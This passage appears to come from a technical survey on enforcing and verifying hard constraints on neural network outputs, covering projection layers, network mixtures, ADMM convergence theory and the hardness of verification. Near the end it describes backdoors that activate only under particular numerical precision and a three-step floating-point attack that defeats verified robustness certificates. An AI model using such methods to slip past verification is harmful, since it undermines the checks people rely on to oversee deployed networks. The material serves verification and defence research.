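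The layer gets the projection from Douglas–Rachford splitting, a close relative of ADMM that here runs inside the network each time it computes an output. For the limit y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, it adds a third variable v and splits the constraint into v = y₁ + y₂ and v ≤ 2. Projecting onto either part alone takes one formula. The algorithm keeps a working point s and repeats three steps:

1. z ← the projection of s onto the equation.
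2. t ← the projection onto the limit v ≤ 2 of a point that combines 2z − s with the raw output.
3. s ← s + ω(t − z), where ω is a step size between 0 and 2.

With v = 3, convenient step sizes and a starting point of (2, 1), the first four values of (y₁, y₂) in z are (2, 1), (1.67, 0.67), (1.56, 0.56) and (1.52, 0.52). Their sums exceed the limit by 1, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.04. The excess shrinks to a third of its previous value in every round but never reaches zero.

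After finitely many rounds, equations hold exactly and inequalities hold only to a tolerance. Grontas and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to the projection if the constraints leave some slack. A user who can't accept any excess can project onto a slightly tighter limit, such as 1.999, and check the sum with one addition before using the output.

Grontas and colleagues' main test uses optimisation problems in which the network receives the right-hand sides of the equations and must return a solution. The larger version has 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. They count a solution as optimal if no constraint is off by more than 0.001 and the objective is within 5% of a conventional solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of the 1,024 test problems, while DC3's constraint violations and objective values were too poor for its solutions to be usable. Training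 on the larger problems took about 14 hours with a general-purpose solver as the projection layer, which they report is orders of magnitude longer than with their own layer.

Grontas and colleagues also plan paths for fleets of vehicles, with limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The longest plans have 750 steps and about 9,000 variables and constraints. The constraints apply to each vehicle separately, and collision avoidance is left to future work. It is not a convex requirement, because one vehicle can pass another on either side but cannot go through it.

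### Curved limits

Many physical requirements are nonlinear. The position of a turning vehicle, for example, depends on the cosine of its heading. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace each constraint with its linear approximation at the current output, take a correction step, and repeat. If r lists the violations and J holds the slopes of all the constraints, each step is

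y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

With ε = 0, this is the HardNet formula, which keeps satisfied constraints at their current values. On curved boundaries, that rule can leave the output stuck outside the allowed set, because the output can only move parallel to a boundary that bends away. A positive ε relaxes the rule and also makes the formula work when there are more constraints than outputs. For the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, a step with ε = 0.3 removes 87% of the excess.

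In Nguyen and Donti's *FSNet* (2025), the layer instead starts from the network's output and minimises the sum of the squared violations with an ordinary unconstrained optimiser. The loss also penalises the distance between the raw and corrected outputs, which pulls the raw output towards the allowed set and so restores the training signal that a projection removes.

Both papers prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, so it falls below any tolerance after enough steps. The conditions are that some allowed output exists, that the slopes don't change too abruptly, and that the total violation has no misleading flat spots. The last is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared slope must be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining violation. The function from the first section shows how this can fail. Suppose the output must satisfy

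3y⁴ − 4y³ − 12y² + 10 ≤ 0

and the network outputs −2. Gradient descent again settles at y = −1, where the left side is 5, although y = 2 would be allowed. HardNet++ also stops moving if it reaches −1.

Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on a vehicle that plans ten steps ahead around an elliptical obstacle, a problem with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. After 500 correction steps, the plans for 100 starting positions violated the equations of motion by 0.0013 on average and 0.058 at worst. The worst planned position was inside the obstacle by about 0.3% of the distance to its centre. The minimised objective was on average 1.4% above a conventional solver's, compared with 13.6% for DC3. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, but its worst violation of the obstacle constraint was more than ten times that of HardNet++.

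The convergence theorem doesn't cover this experiment because it requires ε to exceed L/2, where L bounds how fast the slope of the total violation can change. As Goertzen and colleagues write the constraints, the equation for the vehicle's heading alone makes L at least 2, so ε would have to be above 1, and they used 0.3. The method can still work with a smaller ε, as it does for linear constraints, but the evidence that it works here is the measured violations.

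Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on convex and non-convex problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, using 2,000 test cases for each type. They report near-zero constraint violations throughout. On the convex problems, FSNet's objective values were within 0.2% of the solver's on average. When FSNet solved all the cases in one batch on a graphics card, it was 30 to 1,000 times as fast as conventional solvers on a single ordinary processor for convex problems, and 85 to 3,000 times as fast for non-convex ones. When it solved the cases one at a time, it was only 2.7 to 117 times as fast on smooth non-convex problems, and it was slower than the solver on the simplest convex type.

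### A choice between several safe regions

A vehicle heading straight for an obstacle may steer left or right but not go straight on. If y is the steering command, the allowed set might be y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1, which isn't convex, although each half is. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles such unions of polyhedra (regions bounded by flat faces). A second network estimates the raw output's distance from each polyhedron, and the layer projects the output onto the one with the smallest estimated distance. The layer skips any polyhedron that is empty for the current input, and it doesn't change an output that is already allowed.

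If the second network is badly trained, it may map a raw output of 0.2 to −1 instead of 1. That command is worse but still allowed, so safety doesn't depend on how well either network is trained. The guarantee holds to within the solver's numerical precision, provided that at least one polyhedron is non-empty for every input.

For a controller, the difficulty is meeting this last condition at every future step. The safe set must be control-invariant, which means that from every state in the set, some action keeps the system in it. Chung and Kousik first used a double integrator, a point mass on a line whose controller sets the acceleration, with a known invariant set made of two polyhedra. The network had to imitate a given controller as closely as safety allowed. With ordinary training, it reached a loss of 0.000008 but often drove the system out of the safe set. Repairing that network made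 it safe but raised the loss to 0.8, while ShardNet was safe throughout and ended at 0.3.

In a second test, the safe set came from a learned network that takes a state and an action and outputs a value of at most 0 if the action is safe. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the safe actions again form a union of polyhedra, this time between 5,325 and 13,251 of them. With two versions of the learned network that had passed verification, all 3,000 simulated paths stayed safe. With an unverified version, 0.67% of the paths broke the safety limits, because the layer enforced a set that wasn't safe. Verification relied on mixed-integer programs, which Chung and Kousik say scale poorly as the number of state variables grows.

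### Mixing networks with a linear program

*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks and outputs their weighted average, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and no correcting layer. For any fixed input, the average is linear in these weights, so a linear limit on the output becomes a linear limit on the weights, however complicated the networks are.

Suppose that at one constrained input, network A outputs 3 and network B outputs 0, and the limit is 1. If A has weight λ, the mixture outputs 3λ, so λ can be at most 1/3. Let the training losses be 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. For a convex loss, the mixture's loss is never above the weighted average of the individual losses, which is smallest at λ = 1/3:

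0.1·(1/3) + 0.7·(2/3) = 0.5.

A linear program finds the best weights in the same way for any number of networks and constraints. It also gives a multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the loss bound falls as the limit rises. Here the multiplier is 0.2, because raising the limit by 0.1 would lower the bound by 0.02. The method then trains a new network to minimise its own loss plus 0.2 times its output at the constrained input. This sum is 0.7 for both A (0.1 + 0.6) and B (0.7 + 0), so a new network is worth adding if its sum is below 0.7.

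Suppose training produces network C, with a loss of 0.4 and an output of 0.5, for a sum of 0.5. The linear program now gives A a weight of 0.2 and C 0.8. The output is 0.2·3 + 0.8·0.5 = 1, the loss bound falls from 0.5 to 0.34, and the multiplier falls to 0.12. This procedure is called column generation because each new network adds a column to the linear program. It resembles the earlier multiplier methods, except that the linear program computes the multipliers instead of adjusting them in small steps.

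In the cosine example, choosing randomly between two points met the limit only on average. CG4AI averages the outputs for the same input, so the limit applies to the output the user receives.

### When the mixture's guarantee holds

If no combination of the networks trained so far met every limit, the linear program would have no solution. To avoid this, Magnouche and colleagues give each constraint a slack variable, which absorbs any violation but carries a large penalty. For example, if the limit is 1 and the only networks available output 2 and 3, the program still returns a mixture, with an output of 2 and a slack of 1. The guarantee therefore holds only if every slack variable is zero at the end.

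Even then, it covers only the inputs listed in the program. To extend it to a region, the method alternates between solving the program and searching for the worst violation, like the earlier repair loops. Finding no violation proves the mixture safe on the whole region only if the search is exact, which is hard for neural networks. Magnouche and colleagues used NLopt, a general-purpose optimiser that can miss the worst input. They point out that mixed-integer programming could make the search exact for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The networks in their main application use GELU, a smooth activation function, and a softmax output, so that method would not apply to them directly.

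That application is routing traffic through telecommunication networks. A model receives the size of each demand and decides what share to send along each of a few paths. No link may carry more than its capacity, whatever the combination of demands. Of 41 configurations, 38 finished and three reached the limit of 999 iterations. In one of those three, the demand exceeded the capacity. Before the constraints took effect, one link in a Polish test network carried 25% more than its capacity.

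The accuracy of the finished mixtures varied widely. On 10,000 random demands, Magnouche and colleagues compared the load on the busiest link, as a share of its capacity, with the best achievable value. The largest difference was 0.05 in the best configuration and 0.66 in the worst. The slowest run took almost 45 hours, including 42 spent searching for violations.

In the other experiment, mixtures of very small networks, each with four hidden units, classify handwritten digits, and the constraints require the correct label for specified training images. With 1,000 such images, one version satisfied every constraint and reached 85.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 77.3% for a single network. The gain may come from the mixing alone, because a mixture has far more units than one small network and the paper doesn't compare it with a mixture trained without constraints. A second version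 reached its limit of 400 networks with only 69.7% of the constraints satisfied. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that three to six networks are enough to satisfy every constraint of this type.

Magnouche and colleagues say their method has an advantage over HardNet because it needs no correction at run time. They describe HardNet as solving an optimisation problem for each input and as limited to fixed regions, but its main version is a closed formula for limits that change with the input. A mixture also requires extra computation at run time, because every network with a positive weight has to run. Magnouche and colleagues call their mixtures compact, but for the Polish network they list 282 active networks and only 115 generated ones. Ten of the 41 configurations show the same mismatch, so the two columns must count different things.

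### Pairing a task network with a safe network

CG4AI uses the same weights for every input, so one difficult input can force a low weight on an accurate network for all inputs. Constante Flores and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) again output a weighted average, but of only two networks, a task network trained for accuracy and a safe network that provably satisfies the constraints.

The safe network can be as simple as a linear rule. Suppose the output must be at most 2 + x for every x from −1 to 1. The rule 1 + 0.5x is below this limit by 0.5 at x = −1 and by 1.5 at x = 1. Because the rule and the limit are both linear, checking these two ends is enough. For more inputs and constraints, robust optimisation uses duality to make the same check, without the difficult search that a general network requires.

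If the weights may change with the input, a safe output strictly within the limit is enough to correct any task output. At x = 0, the limit is 2 and the safe output is 1. If the task network outputs 4, giving it a weight of 1/3 brings the weighted average to exactly 2. If it outputs 1.7, its weight can be 1. RAYEN, a 2023 method by Jesus Tordesillas and colleagues, also pulls outputs towards an allowed point, but uses the same point for every input. Grontas and colleagues note that this prevents it from handling constraints that depend on the input.

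### Building the bound into the network

SMLE (Francobaldi and Lombardi, AAAI 2025) builds a simple over-approximation into the network by keeping the values of an inner layer between two simple functions of the input, which are trained together with the rest of the network. A proof then has to cover only these functions and the small part of the network after that layer, not the large part before it.

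For example, let the inner value be h(x), computed by a network of any size, and let the output be the smaller of h(x) and 0.5 + 0.4x. For x from 0 to 1, the output is at most 0.9 whatever the value of h(x), which proves that it stays below a limit of 1. If training raised the slope from 0.4 to 0.7, the bound at x = 1 would be 1.2, and the proof would fail. During training, SMLE searches for inputs where the bound exceeds the limit and projects the bound's weights back to values that satisfy it.

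The proof is conservative, since it allows every value between the bounds, including values that h never takes. The bounds also apply outside the interval, so at x = −1 the output can't exceed 0.1, even if the specification sets no limit there. A more flexible bounding function would reduce this side effect but make the proof harder.

### What has to be computable

To use an output layer, a program must be able to compute the allowed outputs from the input alone. In control, the input contains positions and speeds, and the limits follow from the equations of motion. Scheduling and routing also suit these methods, because capacities and deadlines are known. Yes-or-no decisions are harder to handle. If each of 20 machines must be on or off, the allowed settings are about a million separate points, and a layer for convex sets would return fractions.

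To enforce a rule that a car must brake when its camera shows a pedestrian ahead, the layer would need another network to detect the pedestrian. The layer would guarantee braking whenever that network detects a pedestrian, but not when the network misses one.

For free text, a layer can enforce rules about form. Setting the probability of a listed word to zero at every step guarantees that a language model never writes it, and similar filters can guarantee that the text follows a given format. The model can still give harmful instructions using the permitted words and format. A developer could score each finished answer with a model that predicts harm and replace every answer above a limit with a fixed refusal. If the refusal scores below the limit, no prompt can produce a displayed answer that scores above it. But, as in Safe RLHF, the constraint applies only to the predicted score, not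 to actual harm.

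## How non-convexity limits the guarantees

When no output layer can enforce a constraint, training must find weights that satisfy it, which is a non-convex problem. Training can stop at weights that violate the constraint even though others would satisfy it. It can also produce a network that satisfies the constraint but performs poorly, or one that performs well but that verifiers fail to certify. Convergence theorems cover some of these training methods, but their assumptions are often hard to meet with a neural network.

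### A violation that never shrinks

Take a problem with a single weight:

minimise ½(θ + 1)² subject to θ³ − 3θ ≥ 3.

The feasible values start at about θ = 2.104. The loss grows with the distance from −1, so this is also the solution, with a loss of about 4.82. In the notation used so far, c(θ) = 3 + 3θ − θ³, and the slope of the loss plus λ·c(θ) factors into

(θ + 1)·(1 + 3λ(1 − θ)).

At θ = −1, the slope of the Lagrangian is zero for every λ. Its second derivative is 1 + 6λ, so the point is a local minimum for every multiplier, and a larger multiplier only increases the curvature. The constraint requires θ³ − 3θ to reach 3, but its value at this point is 2, so the violation is 1. Once θ reaches −1, gradient descent-ascent with step size η = 1 adds 1 to λ in every round and never moves θ. A quadratic penalty doesn't help, because its slope has the slope of c as a factor, which is also zero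 at θ = −1.

In a training log, this failure appears as a constraint violation that stays constant above zero while the multiplier grows linearly. The log looks the same if no feasible weights exist, as would happen here if θ also had to be at most 2. A constraint gradient close to zero confirms that training is stuck, but it can occur in both cases.

Training a ReLU network can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose f(x) = v·ReLU(wx + b) should output 1 at x = −1 and must output at least 1 at x = 1. The parameters w = −1, b = 0 and v = 1 fit the data point exactly, but the unit is off at x = 1, so the output there is 0. Small changes to the parameters leave the unit off, so the gradient of the constraint is zero and stays zero when scaled by any multiplier. Yet w = 0, b = 1 and v = 1 would satisfy both requirements by giving an output of 1 everywhere.

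One remedy is to restart training from other weights. In the first example, suppose each run starts with λ = 0 and ρ = 1. If gradient descent takes small steps, every start above about θ = 1.07 leads close to the solution, and the multiplier updates then move θ the rest of the way. Any lower start leads to −1. A start drawn uniformly from −3 to 3 therefore succeeds 32% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 86% of the time. Raising ρ moves the threshold towards 1 but never past it. For a large network, nobody knows what share of starts would succeed, and each one requires a full training run.

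A wider network reduces the problem with inactive units. If each of ten units has an even chance of being on at the constrained input when training starts, all ten are off in about one case in a thousand. A single active unit gives the constraint a nonzero gradient for the multiplier to scale, but following that gradient may still not lead to a feasible network.

A projection avoids the trap because it moves θ directly to the feasible set without using the slope of c. With ρ = 1 and a start at zero, the ADMM loop from the pruning examples moves θ through −0.5, 1.85, 1.98 and 2.04, while the projected copy is at 2.104 from the first round. Behavioural constraints on the weights of a general network have no tractable projection, so they can't be enforced this way.

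### What convergence theorems for ADMM assume

For convex problems, ADMM converges under weak conditions. Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015), in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, extend the theory to problems of the form

minimise f(x) + h(y) subject to Ax + By = 0.

Here x may consist of several blocks, which the algorithm updates in turn, and y is always the last block before the multiplier. The theorem has five conditions:

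- Among points that satisfy the equation, the objective grows without limit as the variables do.
- Whatever x is, some y satisfies the equation.
- For any given contribution to the equation, each block has a single best value, and this value changes at most in proportion to the contribution.
- The function f is a smooth function plus a separate term for each block. The first block's term can be almost anything, including a non-convex constraint, while the others must be fairly regular.
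- The function h is smooth, which means that its slope changes at most in proportion to y.

The penalty ρ must also be large enough, and the algorithm must solve each subproblem either exactly or with errors whose sum is finite.

The proof tracks the augmented Lagrangian. In each round, updating x and y lowers it, and updating the multiplier raises it. Because y is updated last before the multiplier and h is smooth, the gradient of h at y determines the relevant part of the multiplier, so the multiplier can change only about as much as y does. If ρ is large enough, the decrease outweighs the increase. The augmented Lagrangian therefore falls in every round, and because it is bounded below, the changes between rounds shrink to zero.

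The theorem guarantees that the variables stay bounded and that every point they keep returning to is a stationary point at which the equation holds. Under a further technical condition, they settle at one such point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. The theorem covers the earlier example of pruning two weights if each round projects first and trains second, and the proof's threshold is then ρ = 6. But the worse answer, (0, 2), is a fixed point for every ρ ≥ 1.5, whichever step comes first. So at every ρ for which the proof guarantees convergence, ADMM may still settle at a loss of 4.5 instead of 2.

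Wang and colleagues use counterexamples to show that two of the conditions can't simply be dropped. In the first, a point must lie on the horizontal axis and be one of (0, 0), (2, 1) or (2, −1), so only (0, 0) is feasible. ADMM gives each requirement its own copy of the point, and y has to equal both copies. When the copies differ, no y can equal both, which breaks the second condition. If ADMM starts at y = (2, 0.5) with multipliers of zero, the horizontal coordinate of every copy stays at 2, so the algorithm never finds the feasible point.

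The other counterexample minimises |y| − |x| subject to x = y, with x between −1 and 1. The objective is zero at every feasible point, so all of them are optimal. But |y| has a kink at zero, which breaks the smoothness condition. With ρ = 4 and some starting points, x alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 while y stays at 0. A larger ρ makes the swings smaller but does not end them. The residual in the log stays the same size and changes sign every round.

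Alternating between blocks can also help. On the problem of minimising x² − y² subject to x = y, again with x between −1 and 1, the method of multipliers diverges if its penalty stays bounded. Wang and colleagues prove that ADMM reaches a solution there in finitely many steps for any fixed penalty ρ above 4.

### Why layered networks fall outside the theorem

Splitting a three-layer network along its layers gives the equations

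a₁ = σ(W₁x), a₂ = σ(W₂a₁), a₃ = W₃a₂,

where σ is the activation function. The theorem requires linear equations and one block that can satisfy all of them by itself. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On ADMM in Deep Learning*, explain why no block qualifies. W₂ multiplies a₁ and W₃ multiplies a₂, so none of these four stands alone. W₁ and a₃ do, but changing a₃ can repair only the last equation, and changing W₁ can affect only the first.

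Two years earlier, Zhang and Brand had written in *Convergent Block Coordinate Descent for Training Tikhonov Regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that there was no evidence that network training belonged to the class of non-convex problems on which ADMM converges. They replaced the network's equations with fixed penalties and proved that their alternating method reaches a stationary point of the penalised problem. At such a point, the values in the training problem differ from those the network computes. Zhang and Brand therefore discarded the trained last layer and fitted a new classifier to the features the network produced.

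Zeng and colleagues keep all the network's equations and give each one a multiplier. Each round updates the weights from the last layer to the first, then the activations from the first layer to the last, and finally the multipliers. When a subproblem contains the activation function σ, they replace the subproblem with a local approximation that has a closed-form solution. They prove that the variables converge to a point that satisfies every equation of the network and where the gradient of the regularised training loss is zero. The squared norm of the augmented Lagrangian's gradient, averaged over K rounds, shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The result covers twice-differentiable activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not ReLU.

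The theorem also requires extreme settings. The penalty has to grow by a factor of roughly √(Nnd) from each layer to the one before it, where N is the number of layers, n the number of training examples and d the width. For 4 layers, 1,000 examples and 100 units per layer, this factor is about 630. The coefficient of the regularisation term, which penalises large weights, has to be about a billion times an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes targets scaled so that a network with all weights at zero has a loss of only ½. Unless the constant is tiny, the best solution under these settings therefore has weights very close to zero and is useless.

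Zeng and colleagues call the conditions "a little stringent" and use a penalty of 1 and a regularisation weight of 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. With these settings, their method approximated x² between −1 and 1 with a mean squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. This is good evidence that the method can work on small problems, but it comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

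Xu, Bao and Xing (2022) later proved rates of convergence in *Convergence Rates of Training Deep Neural Networks via Alternating Minimization Methods*. The speed depends on how flat the objective is near the limit, which they measure with an exponent between 0 and 1. If the exponent is at most ½, the gap between the objective and its limiting value shrinks by at least a constant factor every few rounds. At ¾, the gap falls only in proportion to 1/k² after k rounds. To cover the ADMM of Zeng and colleagues, they must also assume that the changes in the activations don't shrink too abruptly from one round to the next. The rates apply only near the limit, and they describe progress towards the limiting value, which may be well above the lowest possible value.

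Even if every assumption holds, "feasible" in these theorems means that the activations in the training program match those of the network. None of these results covers the additional constraint of limiting the output over a region of inputs.

### Near-feasible networks from rich model classes

The theory of multiplier methods partly addresses non-convexity when the constraints are averages. A typical loss, such as the squared error, is non-convex in the network's weights but convex in its outputs. If training could choose any function from a convex set, and at least one function in the set satisfied the constraints with some margin, there would be no duality gap. The gap should therefore be small for a network that can closely approximate every function in the set.

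Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, build on a bound that Chamon and colleagues published in 2023:

duality gap ≤ M·ν·(1 + Λ).

Here ν is an upper limit on the distance from any function in the set to the nearest network, M is an upper limit on how fast the losses change with the outputs, and Λ is the total size of the multipliers in a slightly modified problem. With M = 2, ν = 0.01 and Λ = 4, the gap is at most 0.1. The cosine example has a large gap because no single x comes close to an average of its two endpoints.

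This bound concerns the value of the loss and doesn't identify which weights to use. Even with the best multipliers, some of the weights that minimise the Lagrangian may violate the constraints. Elenter and colleagues prove that all of these minimisers nearly satisfy the constraints if the network is flexible enough. For each one, they limit how far the average constraint values can differ from those of the ideal function. Other things being equal, this limit is proportional to √ν, so making ν four times smaller halves the possible violation, but the limit is never zero for an actual network.

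The result has several assumptions:

- The losses are convex and smooth in the outputs, and the main loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- Some function in the set satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.
- At the ideal solution, no constraint's slope is a combination of the slopes of the others.
- Training finds weights that minimise the Lagrangian, or come close, over all possible weights.

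The last assumption still requires the training step to solve a non-convex problem. Elenter and colleagues defend it with evidence that large networks usually train well, which is reasonable for ordinary losses. The evidence is weaker for a loss with a large multiplier on a difficult constraint. In the example with θ³ − 3θ, gradient descent stops at a local minimum, so the assumption fails.

In their experiment, a small network predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, and its predictions must hardly change on average when a program alters the recorded gender or race. After the accuracy had settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of the iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. Stopping training at an arbitrary iteration would therefore probably produce an infeasible network.

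Earlier theorems avoided this problem by applying to a predictor that picks at random, for each prediction, from many networks saved during training. The constraints hold on average over the saved networks, although an individual network may violate them. In the experiment, the last network did about as well as the random choice on accuracy and fairness. Giving the network more capacity cut the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

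*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) describes the same difficulty for equality constraints. The guarantee applies to the Lagrangian's average value over all iterations, so the last iteration isn't necessarily the best, and recovering one good feasible network can be difficult. In the paper's experiments, though, training with single gradient steps produced feasible networks without an extra recovery procedure. An augmented Lagrangian can also close the gap, but Hounie and colleagues acknowledge that the required strength of its quadratic term isn't known in advance.

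None of this extends to a limit on the largest output over a region. The theory requires the constraint to change little when the average squared difference between two functions is small, but the largest output can still change a lot. The one-input network from the first section, which has a narrow spike near x = 0.401, differs from the constant −0.1 by only 0.018 in root mean square, yet its maximum is higher by 1. A narrower spike of the same height would be even closer to the constant, so no finite M works.

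### How hard it is to verify and to search

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates its specification is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on that input. But an efficient method that always found a violation, or showed that none exists, would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems with no known efficient solution.

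The proof turns a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of m clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false values makes all of them true. In a simplified version of the construction, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and this clause becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The result is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. For each input x, it also subtracts 3m·(x − ReLU(2x − 1)), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so that values in between can't increase the maximum output. That maximum is m if the puzzle has a solution and at most m − 1 if it doesn't. Proving that the output never exceeds m − 1 therefore amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

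Finding weights that satisfy a specification can be much easier than verifying that given weights satisfy it. If the specification allows the same output for every input, a network that always produces that output satisfies it. The problem becomes hard when the network must also be accurate. Even with no specification, training is hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete.

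A specification adds a second difficulty, because confirming that proposed weights are a solution requires verifying the network. The problem is to decide whether there are weights for which the network complies on every input. Problems of this form are often harder than NP-complete ones, though the form alone doesn't prove that this one is.

These results describe the worst case. Trained networks are unlike those built from logical puzzles, and Reluplex proved its first property for most of the ACAS Xu networks. In practice, the hardness appears after training, when a verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a violation.

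### Safe networks without a proof

A relaxation avoids the long search but can fail to certify a network that complies. For example, the earlier network y + ReLU(x − y) has a maximum of 1 but a triangle bound of 2, so the triangle relaxation cannot certify that it stays within a limit of 1.5.

Training against that bound starts with an apparent violation of 0.5. The multiplier grows and pushes the weights until the bound falls, for instance by shrinking all outputs to 75% of their size. The final network is proven safe, but it no longer computes the larger of its inputs, and the change wasn't necessary for safety. This may explain part of the accuracy that Soletskyi and Dalrymple lost on box-shaped regions. If the certified bound stays above the limit while a search for harmful inputs keeps finding nothing, that suggests the bound is loose but doesn't prove it, because a search can miss violations.

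No algorithm that relaxes each ReLU separately can close the gap between what can be proved and what attacks can break. Salman and colleagues called this limit a barrier. To measure its effect, they solved the relaxed problem exactly, layer by layer, on handwritten digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions didn't significantly narrow the gap left by faster relaxations. Most of the looseness therefore came from the relaxation itself, not from the shortcuts that faster methods take.

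No network that computes the larger of two numbers can be bounded exactly with the triangle relaxation. Baader and colleagues found that tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for more functions of a single input.

Verifiers can get past the barrier by treating units jointly, as semidefinite relaxations do, or by splitting into cases. One split is enough for the network that computes the larger of two inputs. The unit is on and the output is x when x is at least y; otherwise the unit is off and the output is y. The bound is exactly 1 in both cases. But each further unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases, which brings back the exponential growth that the relaxation was meant to avoid.

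Over-parameterising a network remedies duality gaps and inactive units, but it makes the network harder to verify. Going from 10 hidden units to 1,000 raises the number of conceivable on-off patterns from about a thousand to roughly 10³⁰¹. If the network has few inputs, the matrix in a semidefinite bound becomes almost 100 times as wide, so each solver iteration takes up to a million times as much computation.

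### Verifying the result of an unreliable search

If one run in five produces a network that passes verification, a developer needs five runs on average. The network that passes has the same guarantee as one from a method that always succeeds.

A developer can safely try many networks and keep those that pass if the check is a proof, but not if it is a random test. Among 100 networks that each violate the specification on 0.1% of inputs, about five would pass the earlier test on 3,000 random inputs by luck, and the developer would mistake them for compliant ones. A correct verifier would reject every violating network, however many the developer submitted. The chosen network's accuracy still needs to be measured on new data, because picking the best of many runs favours networks that happened to do well on the original test data.

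When every run fails, the developer cannot tell whether the requirement is impossible to meet at the desired accuracy, the search stopped at points like θ = −1, or the bound is too loose. In principle, the lower bound that multipliers give on the loss could settle whether the requirement is impossible to meet at that accuracy. But computing this lower bound requires finding the global minimum of a non-convex function, and the result may be uninformative. In the example with θ³ − 3θ, the Lagrangian is unbounded below for every positive multiplier, so the best lower bound is zero, at λ = 0, while the true optimum is 4.82.

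## Checking a claim that a network is guaranteed to comply

Anyone who receives a network with a claim of guaranteed compliance can check the claim without repeating the training. The questions to ask, in order, are:

1. What exactly is the specification?
2. Which inputs does it cover?
3. Did someone verify the final network, as deployed and after any rounding or compression?
4. Did the proof come from a tool independent of the training program?
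5. What numerical tolerance did that tool use?

The order matters because a flawless proof is worthless if it concerns the wrong specification or a different network.

### The specification and its inputs

A specification needs more than a word such as "robust" or "safe". Manganaris and colleagues explain that it needs a formal model of the system, which lists the possible states and the basic statements that are true in each. For the office robot described earlier, one such statement is that the conference room is occupied. If a sensor reports an occupied room as empty, the robot can enter it without contradicting a proof that it never enters an occupied room. Anyone checking the claim should therefore ask how the real system determines whether each statement in the specification is true.

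The supplier should specify the inputs the proof covers numerically, for example as a range for each sensor. Comparing these ranges with inputs recorded during operation shows how often the proof applies. If 2% of recorded inputs fall outside the ranges, the proof doesn't guarantee compliance on those inputs, and the supplier should explain how the system handles them.

A mistake in the specification can also make every network pass. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard format in which the specification defines a violation, and a property counts as proved if no input meets that definition. Suppose a specification limits a distance to between −0.5 and 0.5, the rescaled range the network takes, but also requires it to be at least 55,947 because its author wrote that limit in feet. No input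 can meet both conditions, so the verifier reports that the property holds, whatever the network does.

Two quick tests catch this error. The first is to find one input that satisfies the input conditions and run the network on it. The second is to set the output limit below the network's output for that input and confirm that the verifier reports a violation.

### The network that actually runs

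Pruning or quantising a network invalidates earlier proofs, so the file in use must be the one the verifier checked. Comparing the two files' checksums shows whether they match. But even identical weights can give different outputs on different computers.

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A network that computes

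1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)

should output 0, which meets a limit of 0.5. If the computer works through the bracket from left to right, the bracket comes to 0 and the output is 1. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the output is 0.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) build networks with hidden backdoors that change the network's behaviour only when it runs with a particular numerical precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They point out that verifying in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also runs in exact arithmetic.

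Rounding can also defeat a proof about a network that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that a verifier called MIPVerify had declared robust:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just accepts it as robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the label.
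3. Add tiny random changes, within the permitted limits, until rounding errors alter the label.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same calculations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with a fast convolution method that has larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 with plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics card. Switching to a faster library setting after verification can therefore affect whether the guarantee holds.

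Jia and Rinard argue that a small safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, does not fix this. The margin is not guaranteed to be larger than the error, and an attacker who controls the weights can amplify the error.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the practical risk by testing a certifier whose code was formally verified but which assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, a search found no false certificates for any test image at the usual sizes of change. False certificates did exist for specially constructed images, but only for changes smaller than about two millionths.

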